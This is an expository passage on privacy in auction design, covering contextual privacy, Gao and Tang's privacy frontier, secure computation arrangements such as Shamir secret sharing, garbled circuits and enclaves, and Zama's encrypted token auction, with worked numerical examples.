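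The servers have to generate the noise jointly, in shares, because a single server that drew it could subtract it again. Meisingseth and Rechberger (2025), in *SoK*, survey the versions of differential privacy that researchers have adapted to secure computation. They find a hierarchy in which designers can give up accuracy to get stronger privacy or to trust others less. At the extreme, people trust nobody and add noise to their own reports before sending them. In the poll of 10,000, these separate errors would only partly cancel, and the total would be off by about 1,100 votes on average instead of 10.

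### Asking fewer questions

Besides using cryptography, a mechanism can limit what the coordinator learns by asking participants for less information. In an ascending auction, for example, bidding ends before the winner has to reveal the most they would pay.

Haupt and Hitzig formalize this idea by saying that a protocol, meaning the coordinator's plan of questions, produces a *contextual privacy violation* for a participant if the coordinator can distinguish their valuation from another that would have led to the same outcome, holding everyone else's valuations fixed. In the sealed second-price auction with bids of 30, 50 and 40, the coordinator can tell 30 from 20 and 50 from 60, although neither difference affects who wins or what they pay. The protocol therefore produces a violation for the first bidder and one for the second, but none for the third, because any change to the 40 would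 change the price.

Some rules permit a protocol without any violations. In a first-price auction, the coordinator can lower the price until somebody accepts, and so learns only the winning bid, which is the price anyway. Serial dictatorship, in which people take turns picking their favourite remaining object, also permits such a protocol.

The second-price auction is harder. Suppose the second bidder values the item at 50, and the other two each value it at either 30 or 40. The price is 40 unless both of their values are 30. One of these two must be the first to disclose their value. If the other's value is 40, the price is 40 regardless, so the disclosure was unnecessary. The same obstacle arises in the example of two people who want to know whether at least one of their private bits is a 1.

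Haupt and Hitzig prove more generally that a coordinator who questions people one at a time must violate someone's privacy if the members of a group could change the outcome together but none of them could do so alone. In the *Supplemental Appendix*, they find the same problem in the exchange of houses. Two neighbours swap only if both want to. If neither does, the first one the coordinator asks reveals a preference that made no difference, because the other's refusal would have blocked the swap anyway.

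The designer therefore has to choose whom to protect, and Haupt and Hitzig advise delaying questions to those people for as long as possible. Their *ascending-join* auction starts with two bidders and raises the price until one drops out. The next bidder then joins at that price, and so on. If the second and third bidders start, the third drops out at 40, and the first bidder only has to say that the lot is not worth more than 40 to them, so the coordinator learns nothing superfluous. If the first and second bidders start, the coordinator also learns that the first bidder's value is 30. The winner's exact value stays secret in both cases, so the format suits a seller who wants to protect winners. To protect losers instead, the coordinator can start from a high price and lower it until two bidders have spoken up. This reveals the two highest values, 50 and 40, but shows only that the first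 bidder values the lot at less than 40.

Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal, writing in 2020 about spectrum auctions, also wanted to protect the winner's privacy. Their *unconditional winner privacy* requires that an auction reveal no more about the winner's value than is necessary to establish the outcome, and an ascending auction meets this requirement. Gao and Tang quote their three reasons for wanting it. Winners worry less about misuse of the information. People who find it costly to work out an exact bid are more willing to take part, since the second bidder needs to know only that the lot is worth more than 40. Governments also avoid learning the size of the winner's windfall, which would have spared New Zealand's government its embarrassment.

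*On the existence of unconditionally privacy-preserving auction protocols* (Brandt and Sandholm, 2008) sets a much stricter standard, *unconditional full privacy*. The bidders compute the outcome among themselves and learn nothing else, without a trusted party and without relying on hard computational problems. A first-price auction can meet this standard, but the number of rounds grows exponentially with the length of the bids. Bids of 20 binary digits allow about a million different prices, so the bidders may need on the order of a million rounds, and Brandt and Sandholm prove that no protocol does better. They also prove that full privacy is impossible for a second-price auction with more than two bidders, even if the protocol may reveal either the identity of the second-highest bidder or all the losing bids except one, without names. This impossibility result does not apply to the protocols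 of Ben-Or and colleagues, which also avoid relying on hard problems but assume that fewer than half of the parties collude.

### The Privacy Frontier

Contextual privacy concerns only what the coordinator learns. Gao and Tang, in the October 2026 version of *Private From Whom?*, also consider what bidders learn about each other. In their model, the auctioneer questions one bidder at a time, sees every answer and cannot credibly promise to forget any of them. Nobody uses random numbers or cryptography. Each bidder sees only the questions they are asked, their own answers, whether they won, and what they pay.

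One protocol *privacy-dominates* another if both carry out the same rule and the first never lets the auctioneer or any bidder tell apart situations that they could not tell apart under the second. A protocol lies on the *Privacy Frontier* if no other protocol both dominates it and reveals strictly less to somebody.

Their simplest example is a first-price auction in which Ana and Ben each bid either high or low, and Ana wins ties. Ana wins if she bids high; otherwise, Ben's bid decides the result. In a descending auction, the auctioneer offers Ana the lot at the high price and turns to Ben only if she refuses, so Ben is never asked needlessly. But if Ben's bid is low, he can tell from not being asked that Ana's was high. In a sealed auction, the auctioneer always asks Ben. If he bids low, he learns only that he lost, but the auctioneer learns his bid even when Ana's has already decided the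 result.

No order of questions avoids this. The auctioneer has to learn Ben's bid when Ana's is low. If the auctioneer also learns it when Ana's is high, it learns more than it needs. If it doesn't, Ben can tell whether Ana's bid is high or low.

The general theorem replaces Ben with any bidder i who might have value a or b, and Ana with two possible sets of rivals' values, R and R′. Suppose three things hold:

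- Against R, the outcome is the same whether bidder i has a or b.
- Against R′, the outcome differs between a and b.
- With value a, bidder i would see the same personal result, such as losing and paying nothing, against R and against R′.

Then every protocol in the model either lets the auctioneer tell a from b when the rivals' values are R, or lets bidder i tell R from R′ when their own value is a. Such cases occur in both first-price and second-price auctions, except in very small examples. A designer who reveals as little as possible to the auctioneer must therefore reveal more than necessary to bidders, and vice versa.

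The sealed and descending first-price auctions both lie on the frontier, at opposite ends. Between them, Gao and Tang construct a *descending-holdout* auction, which protects one chosen bidder. Suppose the first-price bids are 30, 50 and 40, and the first bidder is held out. The auctioneer collects sealed bids from the other two, finds that the highest is 50, and offers the first bidder the lot at falling prices, stopping before the price is low enough to lose to 50. The first bidder never accepts, so the auctioneer learns only that their bid would not have won. The other two learn only whether they won. The first bidder is better off than in either standard format, but still learns something about the rivals from how far the offers fall.

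#### Why the ascending auction beats the sealed one

The sealed second-price auction is not on the frontier. An ascending auction leads to the same winner and price without revealing the winner's 50 to the auctioneer. The bidders lose no privacy, because the losers still learn only that they lost, and the winner would have learned the 40 from the price anyway. In a sealed auction, the winner can see afterwards that the distinction between bidding 50 and bidding 45 was irrelevant, since they would have paid 40 either way. Gao and Tang prove that when every bidder answers a single question, which does not depend on what the others do, a protocol is on the frontier exactly when no bidder can ever be sure that such a distinction was irrelevant.

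The ascending auction is on the privacy frontier. The auctioneer learns less in the ascending-join auction, but that format does not dominate the ordinary one, because a bidder who is first asked whether the lot is worth more than 40 learns that 40 is the second-highest value so far.

Inventing a rival bid is also riskier for an auctioneer in an ascending auction, who does not know when the second bidder will give up. Using a fake bid to push the price past 40 may leave the lot unsold.

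The comparison depends on Gao and Tang's assumption that bidders are questioned privately and see neither each other's answers nor how long the auction lasts. In a saleroom, the first bidder would drop out at 30, watch the price climb to 40, and learn as much as from a public result. The model also assumes that bidders answer truthfully, whatever they expect others to do with the information. It therefore ranks formats by what they reveal but does not show how much revenue or efficiency the extra privacy is worth.

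Secure computation avoids the trade-off, which arises because the auctioneer reads every answer. If bids are secret-shared, Ben can send his every time, so he learns nothing from whether he was asked. No server can read his bid, so he loses no privacy by sending it when it isn't needed. The servers can then tell each loser only "you lost" and learn nothing themselves. No conversation in Gao and Tang's model can achieve this for every set of bids. Gao and Tang deliberately exclude cryptography, and suggest that designers first find out what is possible without it and then decide whether the improvement it offers justifies its drawbacks.

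### Whether the improvement is worth the price

Haupt and Hitzig accept that secure computation would remove all contextual privacy violations. Their objections, which Gao and Tang largely share, concern its use in practice.

Cryptographic protection can change what participants report only if they believe in it. Haupt and Hitzig cite a survey in which only 61% of WhatsApp's users believed the company's claim that it encrypts their messages end to end. A bidder who doubts the cryptography will shade a bid just as if the auctioneer could read it. In an ascending auction, by contrast, bidders can tell what the auctioneer has learned from them just by remembering their own answers.

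Cryptography also adds expense and delay. Gao and Tang give the example of spectrum auctions, where a computer must solve a hard graph-colouring problem between rounds and any slowdown could be prohibitive. Even the designers of the Danish sugar beet auction, quoted by Haupt and Hitzig, wondered "if the full power of multiparty computation was actually needed".

Gao and Tang add that quantum computers may break today's schemes. This risk applies to protocols whose security depends on computational problems being hard to solve. Shamir's secret sharing and the protocols of Ben-Or and colleagues do not depend on this, but in practice the servers usually encrypt the channels between them with methods that do.

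Cryptographers can answer that the alternatives also require trust. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) retells a story about Goethe, who wanted to know how much his publisher would pay for a poem. He left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and invited the publisher to make an offer. The lawyer leaked the figure, so the publisher could offer exactly that amount.

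Canetti and colleagues solve Goethe's problem without a lawyer. The seller first sends the buyer a string of numbers that fixes the pricing rule without revealing it, and a proof that the buyer can't gain by lying under that rule. The buyer then reports a value, and the seller announces the outcome with a proof that it follows from the hidden rule. Both proofs are *zero-knowledge*, which means they show the buyer that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. Hiding the rule can matter because a price may reveal the seller's costs. If the seller believes that the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the most profitable price is halfway between the seller's cost and 100, so a buyer who knows this and sees a price of 70 can infer a cost of 40.

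Canetti and colleagues show that the honest parties need essentially no more computing power than in an ordinary sale. They compare trusting their guarantee to trusting the lock icon in a web browser. Most people think the icon means that nobody else can read what they send. It actually means that an eavesdropper would have to solve a problem that experts believe is infeasible, or make an extremely lucky guess. People rely on the icon every day without knowing this, which weakens the claim that participants must understand a scheme before they will use it. The WhatsApp survey suggests that such reliance is far from universal.

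The reply is only partial, because the protocol hides the seller's rule but not the buyer's report. Its low overhead also does not carry over to servers that compute on secret-shared bids, because the seller can prepare the proofs alone, while the servers must keep exchanging messages.

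## Choosing who replaces the coordinator

Who runs the servers that compute on secret-shared bids determines how many parties would have to conspire to read a bid, whether bidders can go offline after submitting, and what happens when a party cheats or drops out. Some designs have the bidders run the whole computation themselves, while others rely on outside organisations, a protected processor or a promise to reveal the bids later.

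### The participants themselves

If the participants hold the shares, nobody has to find or pay outsiders. But every participant must stay online until the result is ready, because the others need that participant's shares. Heirs dividing an estate might accept this requirement, but thousands of farmers would not.

Participants also have reasons to learn each other's preferences. If the bidders who offered 30, 50 and 40 split their bids among themselves with a threshold of two, the two losers can combine their shares and read the winner's bid of 50. Some protocols keep a bid secret unless all the other participants collude, but a single participant can stop the computation in those protocols.

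Entering under several names makes both problems worse. A seller who enlists three friends to bid against three real bidders controls half of the parties, so the honest parties are no longer a majority. The seller can also profit by having a friend quit. Suppose one friend bids 60 against real bids of 30, 50 and 40. The friend wins, so the seller learns that no real bidder offered that much. The friend then fakes a computer failure before the others receive the result, and everyone starts again. By trying lower bids in later runs, the seller can push the price from 40 to nearly 50.

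Ferreira (2026) calls this a "free option" in *Credible Auctions via MPC Gadgets*. It follows from Richard Cleve's 1986 theorem that two parties cannot toss a fair coin over a network if one of them may stop as soon as they see the result. The free option also undermines Brandt's suggestion that the seller collect the final shares, because a seller with friends among the bidders does have a reason to leave early.

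Ferreira's remedy is to use MPC only to find out who won, so a seller who quits at that point has learned nothing about the price. The price is then determined step by step, and anyone who stops pays a penalty. The penalty is large enough if it is at least the sum of what the seller could expect to earn by selling to each bidder alone. For a bidder whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the best price is 50, which the bidder accepts half the time, so the expected revenue is 25. With three such bidders, a penalty of 75 is enough. The proof requires that extremely high values be sufficiently rare.

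### A few servers with opposed interests

Bidders can instead send one share to each of a few servers and go offline. The servers should belong to organisations that would not want to help each other, as in Denmark, where the sugar processor, the growers' association and a research project ran them. With three servers and a threshold of two, a bid leaks only if two of them collude.

If one of three servers goes offline, the other two can still rebuild the bids, but the computation stops because the standard way of multiplying shared numbers needs all three. A server that lies about its shares may also change the price without the others noticing. Larger groups can prevent this. *MPC-EVM* (Zhou, Li and Long, 2025) describes protocols in which fewer than a third of the parties may be malicious. Each share comes with a public *commitment*, a scrambled copy that fixes the share without revealing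 it. A party whose share does not match its commitment is excluded, and the others rebuild the value from the remaining shares. In the paper's voting example, every voter pays a deposit, and a cheater's deposit goes to the other voters and the organiser.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether the servers are independent. Naor and colleagues pointed out that servers in such protocols exchange many rounds of messages, so an outside organisation has little reason to commit resources to every auction. The auctioneer may then end up running all the servers, and secret sharing would protect the bids from intruders but not from the auctioneer.

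### Two servers and a garbled circuit

Naor and colleagues wanted to demand as little as possible of the second organisation, so they used *garbled circuits*, a technique usually credited to Yao. One server prepares a scrambled version of the auction program and the other runs it.

The program consists of gates, each of which turns one or two bits into another bit. Suppose Ana and Ben each bid low (0) or high (1), and a gate outputs 1 only if Ana's bid is higher. The server that prepares the program replaces each possible value of every bit with a random string, called a label. Ana's possible bids become A0 and A1, Ben's become B0 and B1, and the two answers become W0 and W1. For each combination of bids, the server encrypts the label of the correct answer.

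| Ana's bid | Ben's bid | Is Ana's higher? | Encrypted entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | W0, locked with A0 and B0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | W0, locked with A0 and B1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | W1, locked with A1 and B0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | W0, locked with A1 and B1 |

The second server receives only the last column's encrypted entries, in shuffled order. If it holds A1 and B0, it can decrypt only one entry, which contains W1. Because the labels are random, A1 does not reveal that the bid is high. In a full auction, the server would use W1 to decrypt entries in later gates. The first server reveals the meaning of the labels only for the program's final outputs, so the second learns the winner and the price but none of the intermediate results.

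#### Oblivious transfer

The second server must receive exactly one label for each bit of each bid. If it had both A0 and A1, it could run the program with either bid and compare the results. The first server, which knows what the labels mean, must not learn which label the second server received.

*Oblivious transfer* meets both requirements. A sender holds two strings, and a receiver obtains one of them. The sender does not learn which one, and the receiver learns nothing about the other. Juels and Szydlo give a version based on cube roots in *A Two-Server, Sealed-Bid Auction Protocol*. The arithmetic is modulo a large number whose prime factors only the sender knows, so only the sender can compute cube roots.

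1. The sender locks the two strings with keys k₀ and k₁ and announces a random number C.
2. The receiver picks a secret random number x. To get string 0, the receiver sends the pair (x³, Cx³). To get string 1, the receiver sends (x³/C, x³).
3. The sender checks that the second number is C times the first, takes the cube root of each, multiplies the roots by k₀ and k₁ respectively, and returns the two products.
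4. The receiver divides the product for the chosen string by x, which gives the key to that string.

The product for the other string also contains the cube root of C or its inverse, which the receiver cannot compute. The sender learns nothing about the choice, because x is random and either choice is equally likely to produce any given pair.

#### The auctioneer and the auction issuer

In the auction that Naor and colleagues designed, the issuer prepares the garbled program and the auctioneer runs it. In a three-way version of oblivious transfer, the issuer supplies two labels, the bidder chooses one, and the auctioneer receives it without learning which bit it represents.

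Each bidder sends one message to the auctioneer and can then leave. The issuer never deals with the bidders, does not need to know who they are, and answers the auctioneer only once. An established company, such as a bank, could therefore act as issuer for many small auctioneers. As long as the auctioneer and the issuer do not collude with each other, either can conspire with any number of bidders and still learn no more about the remaining bids than if a trusted party had run the auction.

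The auctioneer also has to check that the issuer garbled the right program. To allow this, the issuer prepares several garbled copies. The auctioneer picks some for the issuer to unlock, inspects those, and runs the rest. An issuer that includes a dishonest copy may be caught.

The check did not cover the labels the issuer sent during the transfer. Markus Jakobsson and Ari Juels noted the flaw in a footnote, and Juels and Szydlo explained it. The auctioneer cannot tell whether a label stands for the bit the bidder chose or the opposite bit, so a dishonest issuer can send the wrong label. In seven binary digits, 40 is 0101000 and 49 is 0110001. By choosing the labels for the third bidder's bid, the issuer could change the bid to 49 without learning that it was 40, and the second bidder would pay 49.

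Juels and Szydlo repaired the protocol by making the issuer commit to both labels in advance. The issuer lists the two commitments in random order and also commits to the order. The bidder splits the chosen bit into two shares and sends one, encrypted, to the issuer and the other to the auctioneer. The issuer then opens one of the commitments. The auctioneer can check that this was the right one, without learning the order or the bidder's bit, because the encryption method allows it to combine encrypted bits. The new version also requires much less computation from bidders, though slightly more from the servers.

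Either server can still halt the auction by not responding. Bidders who worry about collusion can add more parties. In *t-Private and t-Secure Auctions*, 2t + 1 parties build the garbled circuit together, and up to t semi-honest parties can collude without learning anything, so three parties are enough to protect against one semi-honest party.

### Bidders working on encrypted bids

Brandt's auctions need no auctioneer or outside servers. The bidders jointly create an encryption key, and each keeps a share of the matching decryption key. They combine the encrypted bids and then all help to decrypt the result. Decrypting an individual bid would also require every bidder's cooperation, so a bidder can keep their own bid secret by refusing to help decrypt it.

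*Cryptobazaar* (Novakovic, Kavousi and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach but uses an auctioneer to pass on messages. Bidders need not trust the auctioneer or know one another. For each possible price, every bidder submits a disguised yes or no on whether they would pay that much. Everyone learns only whether at least one bidder said yes. With bids of 30, 50 and 40, there is a yes at every price up to 50 and none at 51.

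A method called *anonymous veto* combines the bidders' answers for a single price. Each bidder picks a secret number and publishes it in a scrambled form that others can add and subtract but not unscramble. Each bidder then adds up the published numbers of everyone earlier in the list and subtracts those of everyone later. To say no, a bidder multiplies the result by their own secret number, and to say yes, by a new random number. If everyone says no, the answers add up to zero.

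For example, let the three secrets be 2, 3 and 5.

| Bidder | Secret | Earlier minus later | Answer for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | −3 − 5 = −8 | −16 |
| Second | 3 | 2 − 5 = −3 | −9 |
| Third | 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 25 |

The sum is zero because the product of any two secrets appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the third bidder says yes and picks the random number 7, their answer changes from 25 to 35 and the sum becomes 10. In the real protocol, scrambling prevents the others from telling whether an answer is 25 or 35, so they learn only that somebody said yes.

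A bidder's answers stay private unless all the other bidders collude. But each bidder has to send a second message after seeing everyone's first one. For example, if the third bidder drops out in between, the remaining answers add up to −25, which looks like a yes, so the others have to start again. Zero-knowledge proofs expose any bidder who sends a malformed bid, and anyone can check the proofs on a public log. The organisers have to handle any penalties themselves.

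Novakovic and colleagues protect losing bidders better than the winner. Their second-price version reveals the highest bid as well as the price, so the machinery supplier in the quarry example would still learn that the licence was worth 50.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program inside an *enclave*, a protected area of memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The processor can also sign a report identifying the program it is running. Bidders check the report and send encrypted bids, which the program decrypts and compares as ordinary numbers.

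In *Cross-Chain Sealed-Bid Auctions Using Confidential Compute Blockchains*, Gebele, Mutzel and colleagues (2025) built a first-price auction on two blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep in agreement. One runs the auction program in enclaves, and the other, Ethereum, holds the money and the item for sale. The seller transfers the item to an address that the enclave controls. Each bidder receives a private address and pays their bid into it. After the deadline, anyone can trigger the program to check the balances, pick the winner and sign the payments.

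Bidders act only at the start, and they cannot withdraw a bid because the enclave already controls the money. But the final payments reveal the bids and the addresses that made them, so losing bids stay secret only until the sale ends.

The design also depends heavily on secure hardware. Gebele and colleagues acknowledge that a breach of one enclave would expose the keys that control the payments, allowing the attacker to steal all the funds. In October 2025, researchers published two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server taps the connection between its processor and memory to recover the keys used to sign the reports.

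Even if an enclave's security holds, someone has to install and update the program and keep the machine running, and that person can at least switch it off. Bidders can see from the signed report which program is running, but they still need someone they trust to read the program and confirm that it follows the auction rules.

### Committing now and revealing later

The simplest arrangement hides bids only until bidding closes. *Novel Blockchain-based Protocols for Electronic Voting and Auctions* (Lin, 2025) explains the usual method. A bidder combines the bid with a random number and publishes the *hash* of the two, a short code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. After the deadline, the bidder reveals the bid and the random number, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that neither has changed. If the hash covered only the bid, a rival could find a whole-number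 bid from 0 to 100 by hashing every possibility.

Having bidders commit to their bids and open them later requires no servers, and no amount of collusion reveals a bid early. But bidders have to come back to open their bids, and opening a bid makes it public. The seller can also use false bids to raise the price. In a second-price auction, for example, a seller can submit false bids of 45, 49 and 60, wait until the real bidders have revealed 30, 50 and 40, and then open only the 49, which raises the price from 40 to 49.

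A deposit that bidders lose if they fail to open a bid can deter this. The seller in the example gains 9 and forfeits two deposits, so deposits of 5 would make the trick unprofitable. But in general the seller does not know in advance how much there is to gain. Ferreira notes that if very high values are common enough, no finite penalty suffices for this kind of auction.

Bidders can also back out by emptying their accounts during the opening stage, so that their bids fail for lack of funds, as Tyagi, Arun and colleagues point out. Their system, Riggs, uses *timed commitments*, which others can force open after a long computation, along with a proof that the bidder has enough money to cover the bid. Alpos, Heimbach and colleagues (2025) list further drawbacks of running commit-and-reveal auctions on a blockchain. Observers can see when each bidder acted, every bidder pays a transaction fee,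 and the auction must wait for several rounds of new ledger entries.

Lin's design keeps the losing bids private. It finds the highest bid by moving down a tree of price ranges, halving the range at each step, and makes public only the highest bid and who placed it. A range of a million prices takes about 20 steps.

### A token sale on encrypted bids

In January 2026, the cryptography company Zama sold digital tokens in an auction that combined several of these techniques, and published the design. Bidders encrypted their bids with *fully homomorphic encryption*, which lets computers calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The result is also encrypted, so the bidders' privacy depends on who holds the decryption key.

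Thirteen organisations created the key together in November 2025, and each holds a share. According to Zama's *KMS*, which describes the key service, nine of them must take part to decrypt a value reliably even if others misbehave. The security guarantee holds only if no more than four misbehave, so a cautious bidder would worry about five colluders rather than nine. Each organisation also keeps its share in an Amazon enclave, which colluders would have to get past. According to Zama's announcement of the key's creation, this would require Amazon's help.

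Operators of the network earn rewards in the token that was for sale, so the organisations' interests are not opposed as a buyer's and a seller's are. Zama relies instead on their reputations, since they have large businesses elsewhere that a scandal could damage.

Bidders had four days to submit bids and could then go offline until they collected their tokens. Zama's *How it works* explains that a bid larger than the bidder's encrypted balance was invalid. Each bid's price was public and only its quantity was secret. The amount of money people converted into encrypted form was also public, so Zama advised bidders to convert more than they intended to bid.

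The pricing rule was not strategyproof. The program filled bids from the highest price down, and every winner paid the lowest winning price. In Zama's example, 1,000 tokens are for sale. Alice bids $5 each for 400, Bob $4 each for 600 and Charlie $3 each for 300. Alice and Bob take all the tokens and pay $4 each. But if Bob had bid $3.50, he would have received the same 600 tokens and saved $300. Encryption hid how many tokens Charlie wanted, which made it riskier for Bob to bid less, but Bob could see that Charlie's price was $3.

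Zama's encrypted token auction drew $118.5 million in commitments from 11,103 bidders and cleared at $0.05 per token, according to Zama figures cited in The Defiant's *Zama’s Encrypted Ethereum Token Auction Draws $118M in Commitments*. FinTech Global's *Arcium ecosystem surpasses $7.5m with Bench and Crafts* describes a sealed-bid token auction on the Solana blockchain that uses Arcium, a network that computes on encrypted data, to keep bids secret. *Secure Vickrey Auctions for Online Advertising* presents Obsidian, an MPC system for the second-price auctions that sell advertising space each time someone opens a web page. Obsidian is designed to reveal only the winner and the price, even when some parties are malicious.

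### Matching the arrangement to the situation

The best choice depends mainly on whether bidders can stay online, whether suitable outsiders exist, and how long the bids need to stay secret.

| Arrangement | Bids leak if | Bidders' part | If someone cheats or quits | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants compute on shares | half of them collude, in honest-majority protocols | stay online throughout | the rest can finish if enough honest parties remain | small groups with reliable connections, such as committees or heirs |
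| A few servers compute on shares | enough servers to reach the threshold collude, such as two of three | send shares once | a large enough group can exclude a cheat and finish; a group of three may have to stop | many bidders, and several organisations with opposed interests |
| Two servers use a garbled circuit | both servers collude | send one message | the repaired protocol detects altered bids, but either server can halt it | many bidders, and only one outside organisation willing to help |
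| Bidders process encrypted bids | all the other bidders collude | return for each round | proofs expose cheats; if a bidder quits, the others start again | bidders who trust no outsider and can respond promptly |
| Secure hardware | someone breaks into the enclave | send one bid | a signed report shows which program ran, but the operator can switch the machine off | fast or complex auctions whose bids are not worth an elaborate attack |
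| Commit and reveal | bidders open them, as the rules require | return to open the bid | a bidder can refuse to open and lose a deposit | sales where publishing every bid afterwards does no harm |

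## Turning preferences into shares

The Danish sugar beet auction and the private cake-cutting protocol both protect reports with Shamir's secret sharing. The scheme splits one whole number at a time, so participants must first write their preferences as whole numbers.

### A bid as a point on a line

Suppose there are three servers with a threshold of two, and a bidder wants to bid 7. All arithmetic is *modulo* 101, meaning each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 101. For example, 112 becomes 11, and −10 becomes 91.

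1. The bidder picks a random number from 0 to 100, here 4, and forms the line 7 + 4x. At x = 0, the height of the line is the bid.
2. The bidder computes the height at x = 1, 2 and 3, which gives 11, 15 and 19.
3. The bidder sends 11 to the first server, 15 to the second and 19 to the third over private channels, and deletes the line.

Two points determine a line, so any two servers can rebuild the bid. The first and second compute 2·11 − 15 = 7. The second and third compute 3·15 − 2·19 = 7. The first and third compute (3·11 − 19)/2 = 7.

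A single server learns nothing about the bid from its share. The first server's share of 11 could come from a bid of 0 with a slope of 11, a bid of 30 with a slope of 82, or a bid of 50 with a slope of 62. Every bid from 0 to 100 fits exactly one slope, and the bidder was equally likely to pick any slope. A slope of 0 must be possible, even though every share would then equal the bid, because otherwise the first server could rule out a bid of 11.

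Secrecy depends on the modulus. In ordinary arithmetic, with slopes from 0 to 100, a share of 11 would prove that the bid was at most 11. The modulus must also be prime. Modulo 100, the second server's share would be the bid plus an even number, so it would reveal whether the bid was odd. The first and third servers together could work out only that twice the bid leaves a remainder of 14, so they could not tell whether the bid was 7 or 57.

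For a threshold of t, the bidder uses a random polynomial of degree at most t − 1,

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹,

where s is the secret, and the other coefficients are independent and equally likely to be any number below the prime. Server i receives f(i). Any t shares determine the polynomial and therefore s. With t − 1 shares, each candidate for s fits exactly one polynomial, and all these polynomials are equally likely. Five servers with a threshold of three would thus receive points on a parabola. Shamir requires a prime larger than both the secret and the number of servers.

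Each number needs fresh random coefficients. If a bidder used a slope of 4 to share bids of 7 and 10 in two auctions, each server's two shares would differ by 3, so each server could learn the difference between the bids.

The servers can also replace old shares without changing the secret by adding the shares of a random polynomial whose constant term is 0. If they add the line 9x to the example, the shares become 20, 33 and 46. A thief who copied the first server's 11 last month and the second server's 33 today would compute 2·11 − 33 = −11, which is 90 modulo 101, and would learn nothing about the bid. This works only if the servers delete the old shares.

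### Bids, schedules and intervals

A bid for a single lot is already a number. The bidder only has to express it in the smallest unit the auction allows, so that 49.50 becomes 4950.

In markets where people trade quantities, a bid says how much someone would buy or sell at each price. The Danish auction had 4,000 possible prices, so each bid was a list of 4,000 quantities, one per price. Suppose there were only six prices, and a farmer wanted 10 tons of production rights at a price of 3 or less, 4 tons at 4 or 5, and none at 6. The list would be 10, 10, 10, 4, 4, 0. In practice, as Bogetoft and colleagues note, a bidder would enter only the prices at which the quantity changes, and the rest of the list follows from those.

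Sharing only the changes would make the message much shorter, but sharing the full list makes the later computation easier. To find the total demand at a price of 4, the servers add everyone's fourth entry, which each server can do on its own shares without contacting the others. Because all the lists are the same length, they also hide how many steps a bidder's schedule has.

Votes can be handled the same way. A voter who prefers the second of three candidates submits the list 0, 1, 0, and adding all the lists together gives the tally.

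The cake-cutting protocol shares intervals. It treats the ten free machine hours from the earlier example as a line from 0 to 1, so Ana wants 0 to 0.4 and Ben wants 0.2 to 1. Suppose a third participant, Cleo, wants the first 2.5 hours and the time from 6 to 7.25 hours (0 to 0.25 and 0.6 to 0.725). Cleo's 0.725 has three decimal places, more than any other endpoint, so everyone multiplies their endpoints by Q = 1,000 to make them whole numbers.

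| Participant | First interval | Second interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 to 400 | 1,000 to 1,000 |
| Ben | 200 to 1,000 | 1,000 to 1,000 |
| Cleo | 0 to 250 | 600 to 725 |

Ana and Ben each add an empty interval at the end of the day, so that everyone shares four numbers. The empty intervals do not affect the division, and a server that sees only shares cannot tell them from real ones.

The participants don't know at the start how many intervals anyone wants, so Salman and colleagues have them agree on a generous upper limit, say five, and pad every report to that length. The parties that hold the shares then compute the largest number that anyone uses, here two, and discard the extra intervals. A group that does not want to disclose this maximum can keep all five intervals, but the computation then takes longer.

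The choice of Q can also leak information. Salman and colleagues suggest finding the largest number of decimal places with a secure computation, which hides who needs it. But Ana and Ben know they need only one decimal place, so when Q is 1,000, they can infer that Cleo has an endpoint with three. The group can avoid this by fixing the precision before anyone states a preference. If bookings start and end on whole minutes, Q = 600 represents every possible endpoint exactly. With a coarser grid, participants have to round, so their reports no longer match their preferences exactly.

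### How large the prime must be

The prime has to be larger than every number that participants submit and every number that the computation produces. For example, demands of 60 and 70 add up to 29 modulo 101. The servers cannot detect the mistake, because any shares of 130 are also shares of 29.

Subtraction also lowers the largest number the servers can represent. Modulo 101, subtracting 50 from 40 gives 91, so the servers need a convention for telling −10 from 91. The usual one treats the upper half of the range as negative, which leaves only the numbers from −50 to 50.

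Adding up a thousand numbers of equal length makes the result only about ten binary digits (bits) longer, but multiplying two such numbers can double the length. *Secure Computing, Economy, and Trust* (Bogetoft, Damgård and colleagues, 2005), which describes a forerunner of the Danish system, therefore suggests a prime about twice as long as the inputs, to leave room for a limited number of additions and multiplications. The cake-cutting protocol needs this room because it compares averages by multiplying instead of dividing. To check whether 400 minutes for one person is a lower average than 1,000 minutes for two, it compares 400 × 2 with 1,000 × 1.

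The 2008 auction used 32-bit numbers and a 65-bit prime. The prime was longer mainly so that the servers could add a large random number to a value before opening it, a step they use to compare two shared numbers.

### Submitting once and leaving

A bidder could encrypt each share for the server that should receive it and send them all in a single message. With 4,000 prices and three servers, the message would contain 12,000 shares. At 65 bits each, the shares would take up about 98 kilobytes, plus whatever the encryption adds.

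This approach also lets a dishonest bidder send inconsistent shares. If the servers receive 11, 15 and 20, the first two shares give a bid of 7, the last two give 5, and the first and third give 57.

The Danish designers avoided both problems by having the bidder hide the numbers in the list with masks, which are random-looking numbers generated from three short keys. A *pseudorandom function* takes a key and a position in the list and returns a mask that looks random to anyone without the key. The bidder picks the keys and encrypts them so that the first server can read all but the first key, the second server all but the second, and the third server all but the third. For each position, the bidder adds the three masks to the true number and sends the total.

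Suppose a bidder's number is 7 and the masks are 75, 40 and 30. Their sum is 152, which is 51 modulo 101, so the bidder sends 51. Each server knows two of the masks and can turn the 51 into a Shamir share of 7 without contacting the others.

| Server | Masks it knows | Calculation (modulo 101) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 and 30 | 51 − (1/2)·40 − (2/3)·30 | 11 |
| Second | 75 and 30 | 51 + 75 − (1/3)·30 = 116 | 15 |
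| Third | 75 and 40 | 51 + 2·75 + (1/2)·40 = 221 | 19 |

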